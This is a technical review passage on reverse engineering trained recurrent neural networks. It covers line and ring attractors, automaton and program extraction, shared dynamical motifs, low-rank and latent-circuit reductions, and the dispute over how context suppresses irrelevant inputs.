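Fixed points are states where a network can rest, and the eigenvalues at each one describe how the state moves nearby. To infer what the network computes, an analyst also has to work out how each input moves the state among the fixed points and how the output weights turn the final state into an answer. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues did this for networks that classify the sentiment of reviews.

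### Counting words along a line

They trained a vanilla RNN and three gated architectures: the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the update gate RNN. The gates control how much of the old state carries over at each step. Each architecture learned to classify text as positive or negative on three datasets: 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The LSTM trained on Yelp was the main example.

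That network's units show no obvious pattern when plotted one at a time. But two or three principal components capture about 90% of the variance in its states over 1,000 test reviews, far more than before training. In those dimensions, the state starts near the middle and moves in small steps towards a positive or negative end. Words like "amazing" push it towards the positive end and words like "horrible" towards the negative end, while neutral words barely move it. This looks like a line attractor, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived four predictions from that idea.

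| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed points lie along a single curve that lines up with the output weights | Search for fixed points with no input, starting from states the network visits | About 500 points along a curve, whose main direction matches the output weights |
| Every fixed point attracts, except along the curve, where the state stays put | Run the network without input from random test states, and compute eigenvalues | The state nearly stops within a few steps; nearly all modes decay, and a few have eigenvalues close to 1 |
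| Positive and negative words have clearly separable effects on the state | Compute the immediate push from each word | Opposite pushes from positive and negative words, much smaller ones from neutral words |
| The network accumulates those pushes along the curve | Compare the direction of the slowest mode with the direction of the curve | Strong overlap across the fixed points |

They labeled words as positive, negative or neutral using the weights of a separate bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order.

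The tests on words rely on linearising the network around each fixed point. In that approximation, a word with vector $x$, read $k$ steps before the end of the review, changes the final state by

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \left(\ell_a^\top J_{inp}\, x\right).$$

The matrix $J_{inp}$ gives the word's immediate effect on the state. Each term in the sum corresponds to one mode, with eigenvalue $\lambda_a$. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the word's effect goes into that mode, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the mode retains it.

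These two directions can be very different, as a network with two units shows. The Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. Its line attractor runs along the first unit's axis, so $r = (1, 0)$, but the matching left eigenvector is $\ell = (1, 2)$. A push of 1 on the second unit, at right angles to the line, takes the state through (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.25) towards (2, 0), so the network ends up storing a 2. A push of (2, −1) points mostly along the line, yet it halves at every step until nothing is left. An analyst who looked only at the direction of the line would get both cases wrong.

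The eigenvalue determines how long a mode remembers. Writing $\lambda^k$ as $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives a time constant, measured in words, of

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|.$$

An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 1,000 words, and 0.99 gives about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, a mode with eigenvalue 0.999 retains about 84% of its response to the first word, a mode with 0.99 retains about 17%, and a mode with 0.9 retains almost none. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two of around 100, so only one mode retains most of its response to the start of a typical review.

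If we keep only that mode, the network's evidence for a positive review becomes, up to a constant,

$$c \sum_t \lambda_1^{T-t}\, s(x_t), \qquad s(x) = \ell_1^\top J_{inp}\, x,$$

where $T$ is the last step and $c$ measures how well the output weights line up with $r_1$. At each fixed point, $s(x)$ was close to zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones. The network therefore adds up positive and negative words, with slightly more weight on recent ones.

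This formula captures the main mechanism but can't replace the network. The linear approximation was off by about 10% for a single step, and these errors built up over a review, so the linearised LSTM classified much worse than the original. Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute this drop to the approximation, because a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM.

The formula also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network would handle "not bad". This seems to matter more on Yelp than on IMDB. On Yelp, the gated networks scored between 95.0% and 95.9%, compared with 93.4% for the bag-of-words classifier, so they were probably doing more than counting words. On IMDB, the bag-of-words classifier beat all four RNNs, so the RNNs had no advantage that word order could explain.

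The same mechanism appeared in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset. One exception was the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

### Line attractors that are only approximate

Almost any change to the weights destroys a perfect line attractor. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem. This sensitivity seems to rule out line attractors as an explanation of memory in brains, where synapses fluctuate constantly. Training by gradient descent is also unlikely to find exactly the right weights.

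Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, examined what remains after such a change. Their simplest example has two units that inhibit each other:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + \max(0,\, 1 - w x_2), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + \max(0,\, 1 - w x_1).$$

With $w = 1$, every state with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and no negative activity is a fixed point. The eigenvalues there are 0 along the line and −2 across it. Lowering $w$ to 0.99 changes them to −0.01 and −1.99 and leaves only the fixed point in the middle, so the memory fades towards a neutral value. Raising $w$ to 1.01 makes the middle fixed point a saddle with an attractor at each end, so the graded memory becomes a one-bit memory.

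The three systems differ in the long run but behave almost identically over short periods. In all three, displacements off the line vanish within a few time units. With either altered weight, the difference between the two units changes by only about 10% after 10 time units. A network that has to hold a memory for 10 time units could work well with any of the three.

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem Fenichel proved in the 1970s to show that this holds generally. If the continuous attractor is bounded and the state returns to it at a rate safely above zero, a small enough change to the dynamics leaves a nearby set of states with the same shape, such as a line or a ring. This set still attracts the states around it, and the state drifts only slowly within it. Conversely, they prove that if the fastest drift on such a slow set is $\eta$, a change to the dynamics no larger than $\eta$ would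 turn it into a perfect continuous attractor. The drift speed thus measures how far a network is from the ideal. It also limits the average memory error, which is at most $\eta t$ after time $t$.

Long-term behavior depends on details that the bound doesn't capture. Small perturbations can only break the ring into alternating attractors and saddles or turn it into a limit cycle. In a published six-neuron model of the fruit fly's head-direction system, small random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 fixed points on the ring. With fixed points, the remembered angle drifts to a nearby attractor and stays there. On a limit cycle, it keeps moving, and the error can eventually reach 180 degrees.

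Ságodi and colleagues then trained vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs to remember an angle or to track one by adding up turning speeds. All the solutions had a slow ring, usually with fixed points on it. Errors within the 256 steps used in training stayed below the theoretical limit. In the long run, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, so two networks that performed equally well in training could differ greatly on longer trials.

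This answers the objection for networks like these, though the experiment favoured slow rings in two ways. Noise in the states during training rewarded networks that return to the ring after a disturbance. The outputs were also linear, and Ságodi and colleagues mention oscillating memories as an alternative that may need a nonlinear readout.

The claim that a network stores a graded quantity therefore holds only over some period of time, and it should be reported with a drift speed. In the sentiment LSTM, the slowest mode lasts nearly six times as long as the average review, which is long enough for the claim to hold.

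### Attractors as a transition graph

Other tasks only require a network to remember which of several things has happened. For these tasks, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, describe the computation as a directed graph. Its nodes are attractors, rather than units as in the connectivity graph. An edge from one attractor to another means that a large enough push moves the state from the first to the second. The weight on the edge is the excitability threshold, the shortest distance from the first attractor to the basin of the second. For the one-unit memory with weight 2, the threshold is 0.957 in both directions.

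In a large network the shortest way out of a basin may lie in a direction that no input ever pushes. Ceni and colleagues therefore estimate thresholds only along directions that the inputs use:

1. Find the stable fixed points with no input.
2. Run the network on its task, and record how each input pulse changes the state near each attractor.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of those changes.
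4. Place a grid of starting states around the attractor in those directions, run the network from each one without input, and note where it settles.

The nearest grid state that ends at another attractor gives the threshold. The share of escaping states that end at that attractor indicates how easily the network could move to it. The number of grid states grows exponentially with the number of directions, so the method needs inputs that act in only a few directions.

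They tested the method on the two-bit version of the flip-flop memory. Its graph should have four nodes and eight edges, one for each way of changing a single bit, and the network should never use the diagonal edges, which change both bits at once. They trained echo state networks of 500 units. In these networks, the recurrent connections start out random, training fits only the output weights, and the output feeds back into the network. In a network that performed well, the diagonal edges had much higher thresholds than the eight single-bit edges.

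The attractors of that network lay in a plane, and the state stayed near that plane most of the time. But input pulses pushed the state out of the plane, and each switch took place in a three-dimensional space around the starting attractor. Keeping only the two directions with the most variance would have hidden the part of the dynamics that causes the switches.

The graph can also show why a network makes mistakes. Another network had a mean squared error of only about $10^{-3}$ but sometimes gave a visibly wrong output. Its graph contained two attractors that the task doesn't need. One of them produced the output (−0.84, −0.40), and inputs could easily move the state into it from the attractor for (−1, −1). This cause could not be identified from the mean squared error alone.

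### Extracting automata and programs

A transition graph is a finite-state automaton if each input symbol leads from each state to exactly one next state. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the standard method for extracting automata from RNNs to Giles and colleagues, who in 1991 and 1992 grouped hidden states into clusters and treated each cluster as one state of the automaton. The method worked very well on networks trained on simple artificial languages. In 1996 Casey proved that if an RNN robustly learns a language that some finite automaton can recognise, it must organise its state space to match that automaton.

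Clustering hidden states requires a rule for when two of them count as the same. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a strict one, starting with a separate state for every possible input sequence and merging states when every possible next symbol leads them to the same activations. In practice, clusters are less exact, and the same symbol can lead from one cluster to several others. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* therefore takes the most common transition for each symbol and splits clusters where conflicts remain.

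Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned RNNs into Python programs. Their system, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), searches for the smallest RNN that does a task with perfect test accuracy. It simplifies the weights using transformations that leave the network's behaviour unchanged, then looks for structure in the hidden states. If the hidden states form $2^b$ clusters, MIPS labels the clusters with strings of $b$ bits. If they form a regular lattice, it labels them with integers. The network's update then becomes a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

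In the binary addition task, the network receives two numbers one digit at a time, starting with the least significant digits. About 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the current output and the carry. If $c$ and $d$ are the incoming digits, the program sets the output to the exclusive-or of $c$, $d$ and the old carry, and sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of those three are 1. This is ordinary column addition in base 2. Michaud and colleagues then used a formal verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing cannot do.

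MIPS was tested on 62 tasks, all chosen because an RNN could learn them perfectly, and solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

The failures are more informative for interpretability. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity blurred the lattice enough to put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and no short formula fits a table with errors. Others, such as those that report the most frequent digit so far, used continuous variables, so there was no finite set of states to find. MIPS also failed on running sums modulo 4, although an automaton needs just four states for that task. The method scales poorly because it tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters, which means 24 assignments for two bits but about 21 trillion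 for four.

Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata from networks with very large or infinite sets of possible inputs, such as vectors of real numbers.

In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) proved that a tanh network with as few as two hidden units can itself be an exact adder. Anselmi identified separate regions of state space that represent the logical states, and showed that each input sends every state in a region strictly inside the correct next region. Small errors therefore never accumulate, and the network correctly adds numbers of any length. The two-unit solutions came from training, and Anselmi simplified some by hand. Ordinary training tends to give only approximate solutions, so Anselmi changed the loss function,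 and then as few as 16 example sums were enough to learn an exact solution.

Discrete memory is more robust than graded memory. Each region maps inside the next with a margin, so a network with slightly different weights implements exactly the same automaton. But the slightest change to a perfect line attractor, which stores graded memory, removes nearly all its fixed points.

An automaton's states can also be phases of a limit cycle. *Recurrent networks recognize patterns with low-dimensional oscillations* (Murray, 2023) trains a 100-unit network on a task based on the card game SET. The network receives three colours in a row and must output whether they are all the same or all different. Murray expected a web of attractors but found a limit cycle. When no colours appear, the network's state goes round the cycle twice per trial. Purple shifts the phase by 120 degrees in one direction, red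 shifts it by the same amount in the other, and green has little effect. Three identical colours, or one of each, shift the phase by a total of 0 or 360 degrees, so the state ends at the same point on the cycle as it would have without them, while any other combination leaves it a third of a cycle away.

The network therefore adds modulo 3 and stores the running total as a phase. Murray checked this explanation by correctly predicting the final phase for invalid combinations, and by writing down a single oscillator that behaves much like the network. A search for attracting fixed points could not have found these three states, because the network keeps moving at every phase.

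### Parts that several tasks share

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo investigated whether a network trained on many tasks has separate attractors for each one. They trained each network on 15 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. One input indicates the task, another carries the stimulus, and a third is a fixation signal. The network must withhold its response until the fixation signal goes off.

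In the MemoryPro task, the network sees a direction, remembers it through a delay, and then responds in that direction. During the delay, the state sits on an approximate ring attractor that doesn't affect the output. When the fixation signal turns off, there is a ring that does affect the output, and the network responds. To find out whether the two rings are related, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from its delay value to its response value in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each step. They found a ring at every step, and it rotated smoothly as the input changed. They concluded that the two rings are the same ring, which the input rotates into a position where it affects the output.

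Driscoll and colleagues repeated this interpolation between tasks. MemoryAnti is the same as MemoryPro except that the response must be in the opposite direction. In a network trained on both, the task signal moves an unstable fixed point slightly, which sends the state to a different place while the stimulus is on. Both tasks then use the same ring. They call a reusable piece of dynamics like this a dynamical motif. Other examples are a pair of point attractors that stores which of two categories a stimulus belongs to, and a boundary that separates the categories. Tasks still shared motifs in networks that were nearly ten times larger and had no noise, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

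A weakness of interpolation is that most of the intermediate inputs never occur in any task. A smooth path between two sets of fixed points is good evidence that they are related, but a break in the path is weaker evidence that they are separate, since another route between the same inputs might connect them, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge. They found such a break between one task with a delayed opposite response and another with an immediate response.

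To link motifs to units, they measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each period of each task, and grouped units with similar profiles. They then silenced one group at a time by setting the units' outputs to zero. Silencing a group that was active during delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the fixed points hardly moved while the stimulus was on, but in the response period the ring no longer turned towards the output. Silencing a group associated with opposite responses left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged. Earlier work had found that such lesions impair some tasks and spare others. The changes in the fixed points explain this, because a lesion impairs a task if it distorts a motif that the task uses.

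The groups match the motifs only loosely, though. The cutoff between groups is arbitrary, and the researchers had to silence two neighbouring groups together for two of the memory motifs. The approach also depends on units that can't have negative activity. Networks of tanh units had similar motifs, but these were spread across units, so there was no separate group to silence.

Driscoll and colleagues also tested reuse with a transfer experiment. They trained a network on other tasks, froze its recurrent weights, and taught it MemoryAnti by adjusting only the weights from the new task signal. Pre-training on two tasks, one with opposite responses and one with a memory delay, worked about as well as pre-training on all 14. Without the opposite-response motif, learning was much slower and more variable. Tasks that required something no other task did, such as judging whether two stimuli match,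 were harder to learn this way than by training the whole network.

### Hidden states and noise

In all these tasks the inputs determine the correct state, but a hidden Markov model jumps at random among a few hidden states. Each hidden state produces visible outputs with its own probabilities. An RNN can either infer the hidden state from these outputs or generate similar outputs itself.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained GRU networks to predict rewards in a task where an odour usually, but not always, meant that a reward was coming. The best possible predictor would track a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state given everything observed so far. The networks were not trained to track beliefs, yet a linear readout of their activity explained 67% of the variance in the correct beliefs,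 compared with 41% for networks with random weights. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in their dynamics, because only the trained networks' states moved in a way that resembled how beliefs change.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, by Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), vanilla RNNs learned to generate sequences with the same statistics as those from hidden Markov models with two to five states. The networks' only input was random noise at each step. A natural guess is that such a network has one attractor per hidden state and that noise moves it from one to another.

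The trained networks had a single fixed point, where every run without input ended. With noise, the state moved in one direction around a closed orbit, slowly in some regions and quickly in others, and the output probabilities differed between the slow regions. Noise pushed the state outwards and the recurrent connections pulled it back, so stronger noise produced a wider orbit. Models in which every state can reach every other required several orbits, each linking a pair of slow regions. An analyst could have inferred very little of this from the fixed point and its eigenvalues.

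Torre and colleagues instead mapped the orbit by starting many short runs from each location and measuring how many steps the most likely output took to change. In the slow regions it took more than eight steps, and runs from the same state diverged when they received different noise. The state then enters a "kick-zone", where the output takes two to eight steps to change and a few directions become unstable. After that, the state moves to the next slow region in almost the same way whatever the noise.

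In a network that imitates a two-state model, six of the 150 units start these transitions. They form two groups of three, one for each direction. The summed input to these "kick neurons" is strongly negative in the slow regions, so their rectifiers keep them silent. In the kick-zone it rises to about zero, where a little noise determines whether they switch on. Units within a group excite each other and inhibit the opposite group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise over time and drive the kick neurons, each exciting one group and inhibiting the other.

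The result is a fairly regular alternation, which Torre and colleagues compare to self-induced stochastic resonance, a known effect in which noise produces nearly periodic behaviour in a system with both fast and slow parts. The alternation may be too regular to imitate a two-state Markov model accurately. Such a model has the same chance of leaving its state at every step, however long it has been there, so its visits vary widely in length. Torre and colleagues checked how often each output occurred, how often outputs changed, and which output followed which, but all of these could match even if the network's visits were too regular. They also compared whole sequences, which tests timing better but is less specific.

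The evidence for the mechanism itself is stronger because it comes from interventions. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reached them through the larger populations, trapped the state in its current slow region. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the next region. The same manipulations on units outside those populations left the switching intact.

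## Reducing the weight matrix to a small circuit

Torre and colleagues traced the switching in their network to six units with a clear role. But in most trained networks, each unit has several roles, and no single weight among thousands explains much. Researchers therefore look for patterns of weights across the whole matrix. If a few of these patterns generate the dynamics, they amount to a small circuit that an analyst can understand.

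### Connectivity from one pair of vectors

The one-bit memory spread across a population, described in the first section, used the simplest such pattern: a matrix built from one pair of vectors, $W = m n^\top / N$. In continuous time, with a constant input $I_i$ to each unit, the summed input $x_i$ follows

$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\tanh(x_j) + I_i.$$

Inserting the formula for $W$ turns the recurrent term into

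$$m_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j \tanh(x_j).$$

The sum is the same for every unit. Whatever the units are doing, the recurrent connections can push the state only along $m$, and the sum determines how hard. Any part of the state outside the directions $m$ and $I$ decays, which leaves $x = \kappa m + I$. A single number $\kappa$ now describes the recurrent activity of all $N$ units:

$$\dot{\kappa} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j \tanh(m_j \kappa + I_j).$$

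*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) used this reduction to infer a network's behaviour from the angles between $m$, $n$ and $I$. The vector $n$ selects what the network responds to, and $m$ is the pattern of activity the network then produces. $n$ and $m$ are the left and right eigenvectors of $W$, and play the same roles as $\ell$ and $r$ did for the line attractor.

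Whether the network stores anything depends on the overlap $o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j m_j n_j$. With no input and a small $\kappa$, $\tanh(m_j\kappa)$ is approximately $m_j\kappa$, so

$$\dot{\kappa} \approx (o - 1)\,\kappa.$$

If the overlap is below 1, $\kappa$ fades, and at an overlap of 0.9 it fades ten times more slowly than the activity of a unit with no recurrent input. If the overlap is above 1, $\kappa$ settles at a high or a low value and so stores one bit. If $m$ and $n$ are at right angles, the network stores nothing, but an input that overlaps with $n$ still produces activity along $m$ while the input lasts.

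Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed networks for specific tasks this way. A network responds to stimulus A and ignores stimulus B if $n$ equals A's input pattern and $m$ equals the output weights. Giving $m$ and $n$ a shared component that raises their overlap above 1 adds a threshold, so only a strong enough input moves $\kappa$ from its low value to its high one. Two pairs of vectors are enough for a harder task in which a context cue determines whether A or B requires a response. Each pair overlaps along the direction of one cue, so the cue shifts that pair's threshold and stimulus A triggers a response in only one context.

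Their networks also contained random connections, which made the full matrix high-rank. The random part disturbs individual units, but the output averages over them, and its error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. A full-rank matrix can therefore contain a rank-one mechanism. Similarly, *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Herbert and Ostojic, 2022) reports that deleting connections at random from a low-rank network makes the matrix formally full-rank but leaves a few isolated eigenvalues. The dimensionality of the activity can also be a misleading guide to the matrix's rank, because a low-rank network that receives high-dimensional noise can have high-dimensional activity, according to *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025).

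### Why the mix of units matters

A matrix built from $R$ pairs of vectors gives $R$ variables like $\kappa$. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding more pairs does not generally allow more stored states.

They started with large tanh networks in which every unit's entries in $m$ and $n$ are drawn from the same zero-centred normal distribution. The nonzero eigenvalues of the whole weight matrix equal those of a small $R \times R$ matrix of overlaps. Each distinct real eigenvalue above 1 produces a pair of fixed points, but only the pair with the largest eigenvalue is stable, and the others are saddles. A complex pair with a large enough real part produces a limit cycle. Two equal eigenvalues can produce a ring attractor, though in a finite network it is only approximate. Such a network therefore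 has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank, which is too few for the three-bit memory because it needs eight.

Dividing the units into populations with different statistics removes this limit. Suppose that a rank-one network has two equal populations, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the average of $m_j n_j$ in each. Then

$$\dot{\kappa} = (f - 1)\,\kappa, \qquad f = \tfrac{1}{2}c_1 g_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}c_2 g_2,$$

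where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the average slopes of the tanh in each population. A slope is 1 when the units are near zero and approaches 0 as they saturate. Take $c_1 = -4$ and $c_2 = 5$, and give population 1 much larger entries in $m$, so that it saturates first. Near $\kappa = 0$ both slopes are 1 and $f = 0.5$, so small values fade. Further out, population 1 has saturated and $f$ rises towards 2.5, so $\kappa$ grows. Further still, population 2 saturates as well, $f$ falls back through 1, and $\kappa$ settles there. The network has three stable states, at zero and on either side, from one pair of vectors.

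Beiran and colleagues proved that a rank-$R$ network with enough populations can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamical system over a bounded region, but the theorem doesn't give the number of populations required. A network's rank alone therefore gives the number of variables it uses but very little information about the dynamics those variables can produce.

### The latent circuit

Networks trained without a rank limit have no vectors $m$ and $n$ to inspect. Langdon and Engel instead fit a small recurrent network, the latent circuit, to the large network's activity and outputs. They applied this method to a context-dependent decision task, in which a cue determines whether to judge the colour or the motion of the stimulus that follows. Red and rightward motion both call for a right choice, green and leftward motion call for a left one, and the two features often conflict.

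Their trained network had 50 rectified units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, with six inputs and two outputs. The latent circuit had eight nodes, one for each input and output. Its equations are

$$y = Qx, \qquad \dot{x} = -x + \max(0,\; w x + w_{in} u), \qquad z = w_{out}\,x,$$

where $y$ is the activity of the 50 units, $x$ is the activity of the eight nodes, $u$ is the task input and $z$ is the output. Column $q_i$ of $Q$ is the pattern across the 50 units that represents node $i$. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. The fit adjusts all four matrices until the circuit reproduces both the activity and the choices. It never uses the large network's weights.

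Those weights nevertheless have to agree with the circuit. If $y = Qx$ holds at all times, then $\dot{y} = Q\dot{x}$. Multiplying by $Q^\top$ gives

$$Q^\top \max(0,\; WQx + W_{in}u) = \max(0,\; wx + w_{in}u).$$

Where every rectifier is active, the maxima drop out, and matching the terms in $x$ leaves

$$Q^\top W Q = w.$$

The reduction is only approximate in practice, because the fit is imperfect and the states visited during the task cover few directions. It requires only that activity in the eight-dimensional subspace stays there, so $W$ doesn't have to be low-rank.

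The formula also translates a change to the circuit into a change to the large network. The latent connection from node $j$ to node $i$ is $w_{ij} = q_i^\top W q_j$. Adding $\delta\, q_i q_j^\top$ to $W$ changes this connection by $\delta$ and leaves every other entry of $w$ unchanged. In a four-unit network with $q_1 = (1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q_2 = (0,0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, weakening the latent connection from node 2 to node 1 by 1 means lowering the four weights from units 3 and 4 to units 1 and 2 by ½ each. In the 50-unit network, such a change can alter all 2,500 weights, most of them only slightly.

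The eight-node circuit fitted the activity well, with $r^2 = 0.96$ on test data. Its connections were easy to interpret. Each sensory node excited the matching choice node. The motion-context node inhibited both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited both motion nodes. The network therefore suppresses the representation of the irrelevant feature before it can affect the choice. The matrix $Q^\top W Q$, calculated from the real weights, had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted $w$.

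A circuit might fit this well because the task requires certain connections. To check, Langdon and Engel shuffled the activity across trial conditions while keeping the inputs and outputs intact. Circuits fitted to the shuffled data still performed the task, but their connections varied more, so the real activity does constrain the connections.

The perturbation tests are stronger evidence. Weakening the latent inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes should make the network respond to colour on trials where only motion matters, and the corresponding rank-one change to the large network had that effect. Weakening the connection from red to the right choice made right choices rarer on colour trials in both the circuit and the large network. Langdon and Engel then trained 200 networks from different random starting weights. The fitted circuits fell into three clusters, some with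 lopsided connections, but all used suppression.

### The dispute over ignored inputs

In 2013, Mante and colleagues reached a different conclusion after studying networks and monkeys performing this kind of task. In their analysis, the irrelevant feature was nearly as visible in the activity as the relevant one. They proposed that context changes a selection vector, the left eigenvector that determines how far an input moves the state along a line attractor. An ignored input can then be strong and still have no lasting effect, like the push of (2, −1) in the two-unit example of the previous section.

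Langdon and Engel refitted the same recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, 727 neurons in one animal and 574 in the other. In their circuits, context inhibited the irrelevant features, and activity along each fitted axis, motion or colour, was significantly weaker when that feature was irrelevant. When they forced the latent recurrent connections to zero, much of the suppression disappeared. Because the recordings were the same, the disagreement comes from the model rather than the data.

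The artificial network made it possible to test which axis affects choices. The motion signal read out by a trained linear decoder was equally strong in both contexts. But stimulating the units along the decoder's axis barely affected choices, while equally strong stimulation along the circuit's motion axis shifted them. The ignored information was present in the network but had little influence on its output.

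The evidence from the monkeys is weaker. The fitted subspace explained only 11% and 7% of the variance in the two animals, and nobody stimulated these axes. Langdon and Engel instead looked at errors and found that, on trials where colour and motion conflicted, suppression was weaker when the monkey chose wrongly. This fits their account, but it doesn't show that the weaker suppression caused the errors.

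The two accounts may be partly compatible. Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their networks, which they regard as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. On that view, Mante and colleagues identified the dynamical mechanism correctly but were wrong to take the visible irrelevant signals as evidence against inhibition.

A third analysis, *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic), complicates this. It fitted low-rank tanh networks to neural activity. On the same monkey recordings, a rank-one network explained 66% and 57% of the variance in held-out conditions, after preprocessing that removed much of the activity unrelated to the task. The network's motion and colour axes closely matched those from the older regression methods.

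But a rank-one model of this form can't show suppression along its input axes. As in the derivation above, its recurrent connections act only along $m$, so the activity assigned to an input vector is a smoothed copy of that input. In the artificial networks, the context cues instead changed how strongly two populations of units responded, by moving them to flatter or steeper parts of the tanh. Silencing either population in the fitted network impaired performance in one context but not the other, and silencing the same units in the original full-rank network had the same effect.

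There is therefore causal evidence in artificial networks for both gain changes and inhibition between nodes, though the networks had different kinds of units. In the monkey recordings, each research group found a mechanism that its model could represent. A good fit to these recordings can't show which mechanism the cortex uses.

### Finding the weights that the network uses

Another approach is to start from the weights and discard the unnecessary parts. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. The obvious truncation, which keeps the $k$ largest, often works badly.

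Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 100-unit tanh networks on context-dependent integration and on generating sine waves. Fewer than ten dimensions captured over 95% of the variance in the activity. Yet one network needed 88 of the 100 singular components of its weight matrix to match its original performance on the first task, and another needed 86 on the second. Performance also rose and fell sharply as components were added. In the first network, 60 components gave correct choices in two conditions, but adding the 61st made the choice in one of them wrong. The new component slightly changed the flow near the start of the trial, and the state never recovered.

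Part of the explanation is that training barely changed the spectrum of singular values, which depended strongly on the random initial weights. A component can be large and still do nothing if the activity never engages it. For example, the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has its largest component on the second unit. If only the first unit is ever active, keeping that component removes all the recurrent drive that the network uses.

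Krause and colleagues instead ask how much the next state would change if a direction $a$ were missing from the matrix's output. Removing it gives $\hat{W} = W - a a^\top W$. At a state with unit activities $r$, a short time step $\Delta t$ then ends at a different place, and the distance between the two end points is

$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,\left|a^\top W r\right|,$$

where $\tau$ is the units' time constant. They find the directions with the largest $\Delta f$ at more than 100 states along the network's average paths, weight each direction by its $\Delta f$, and combine them into a single ranked list of operative dimensions.

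At any one state, $\Delta f$ is largest when $a$ points along the recurrent drive $Wr$ and zero when $a$ is perpendicular to it. The ranked list is therefore a principal component analysis of the recurrent drive, without subtracting the mean. It keeps the part of $W$'s output that the network's own activity produces. For a rank-one network, the direction that maximizes $\Delta f$ is $m$ at every state.

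With these directions, 15 dimensions were enough for the integration task and 29 for the sine waves. A version for the matrix's input side needed 27 and 41 dimensions. The reduced networks followed nearly the same paths through state space as the originals. When Krause and colleagues calculated the dimensions separately for each context, the two sets were only weakly aligned, and weights reduced for one context performed poorly in the other. The two choices within a context shared most of their dimensions. Neither pattern was visible in the raw weights or in individual units.

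The method guarantees accuracy only at the sampled states. Sampling states at random, or too sparsely along real paths, gave much worse results than sampling enough states along those paths.

A low-rank matrix $W = AB$ can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, because it also equals $(AP)(P^{-1}B)$ for any invertible $P$, so reducing the number of dimensions doesn't by itself identify the circuit's parts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, point out that singular vectors are orthogonal but needn't vary independently. Their method penalises statistical dependence between groups of latent variables, and each group then has its own sub-matrix of weights. On simulated data from two independent three-dimensional systems, all the methods they compared reconstructed the activity about equally well, but theirs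 recovered the two systems most accurately.

### Weak components that correct errors

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan argue that the weaker parts of the weight matrix can serve a separate function. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to run along a track, stop in a reward zone and continue to the end. A cue marked the zone on half the trials, and on the rest the agent had to work out its position by adding up its speed, which varied randomly from step to step. Their main example was a network with 512 rectified units.

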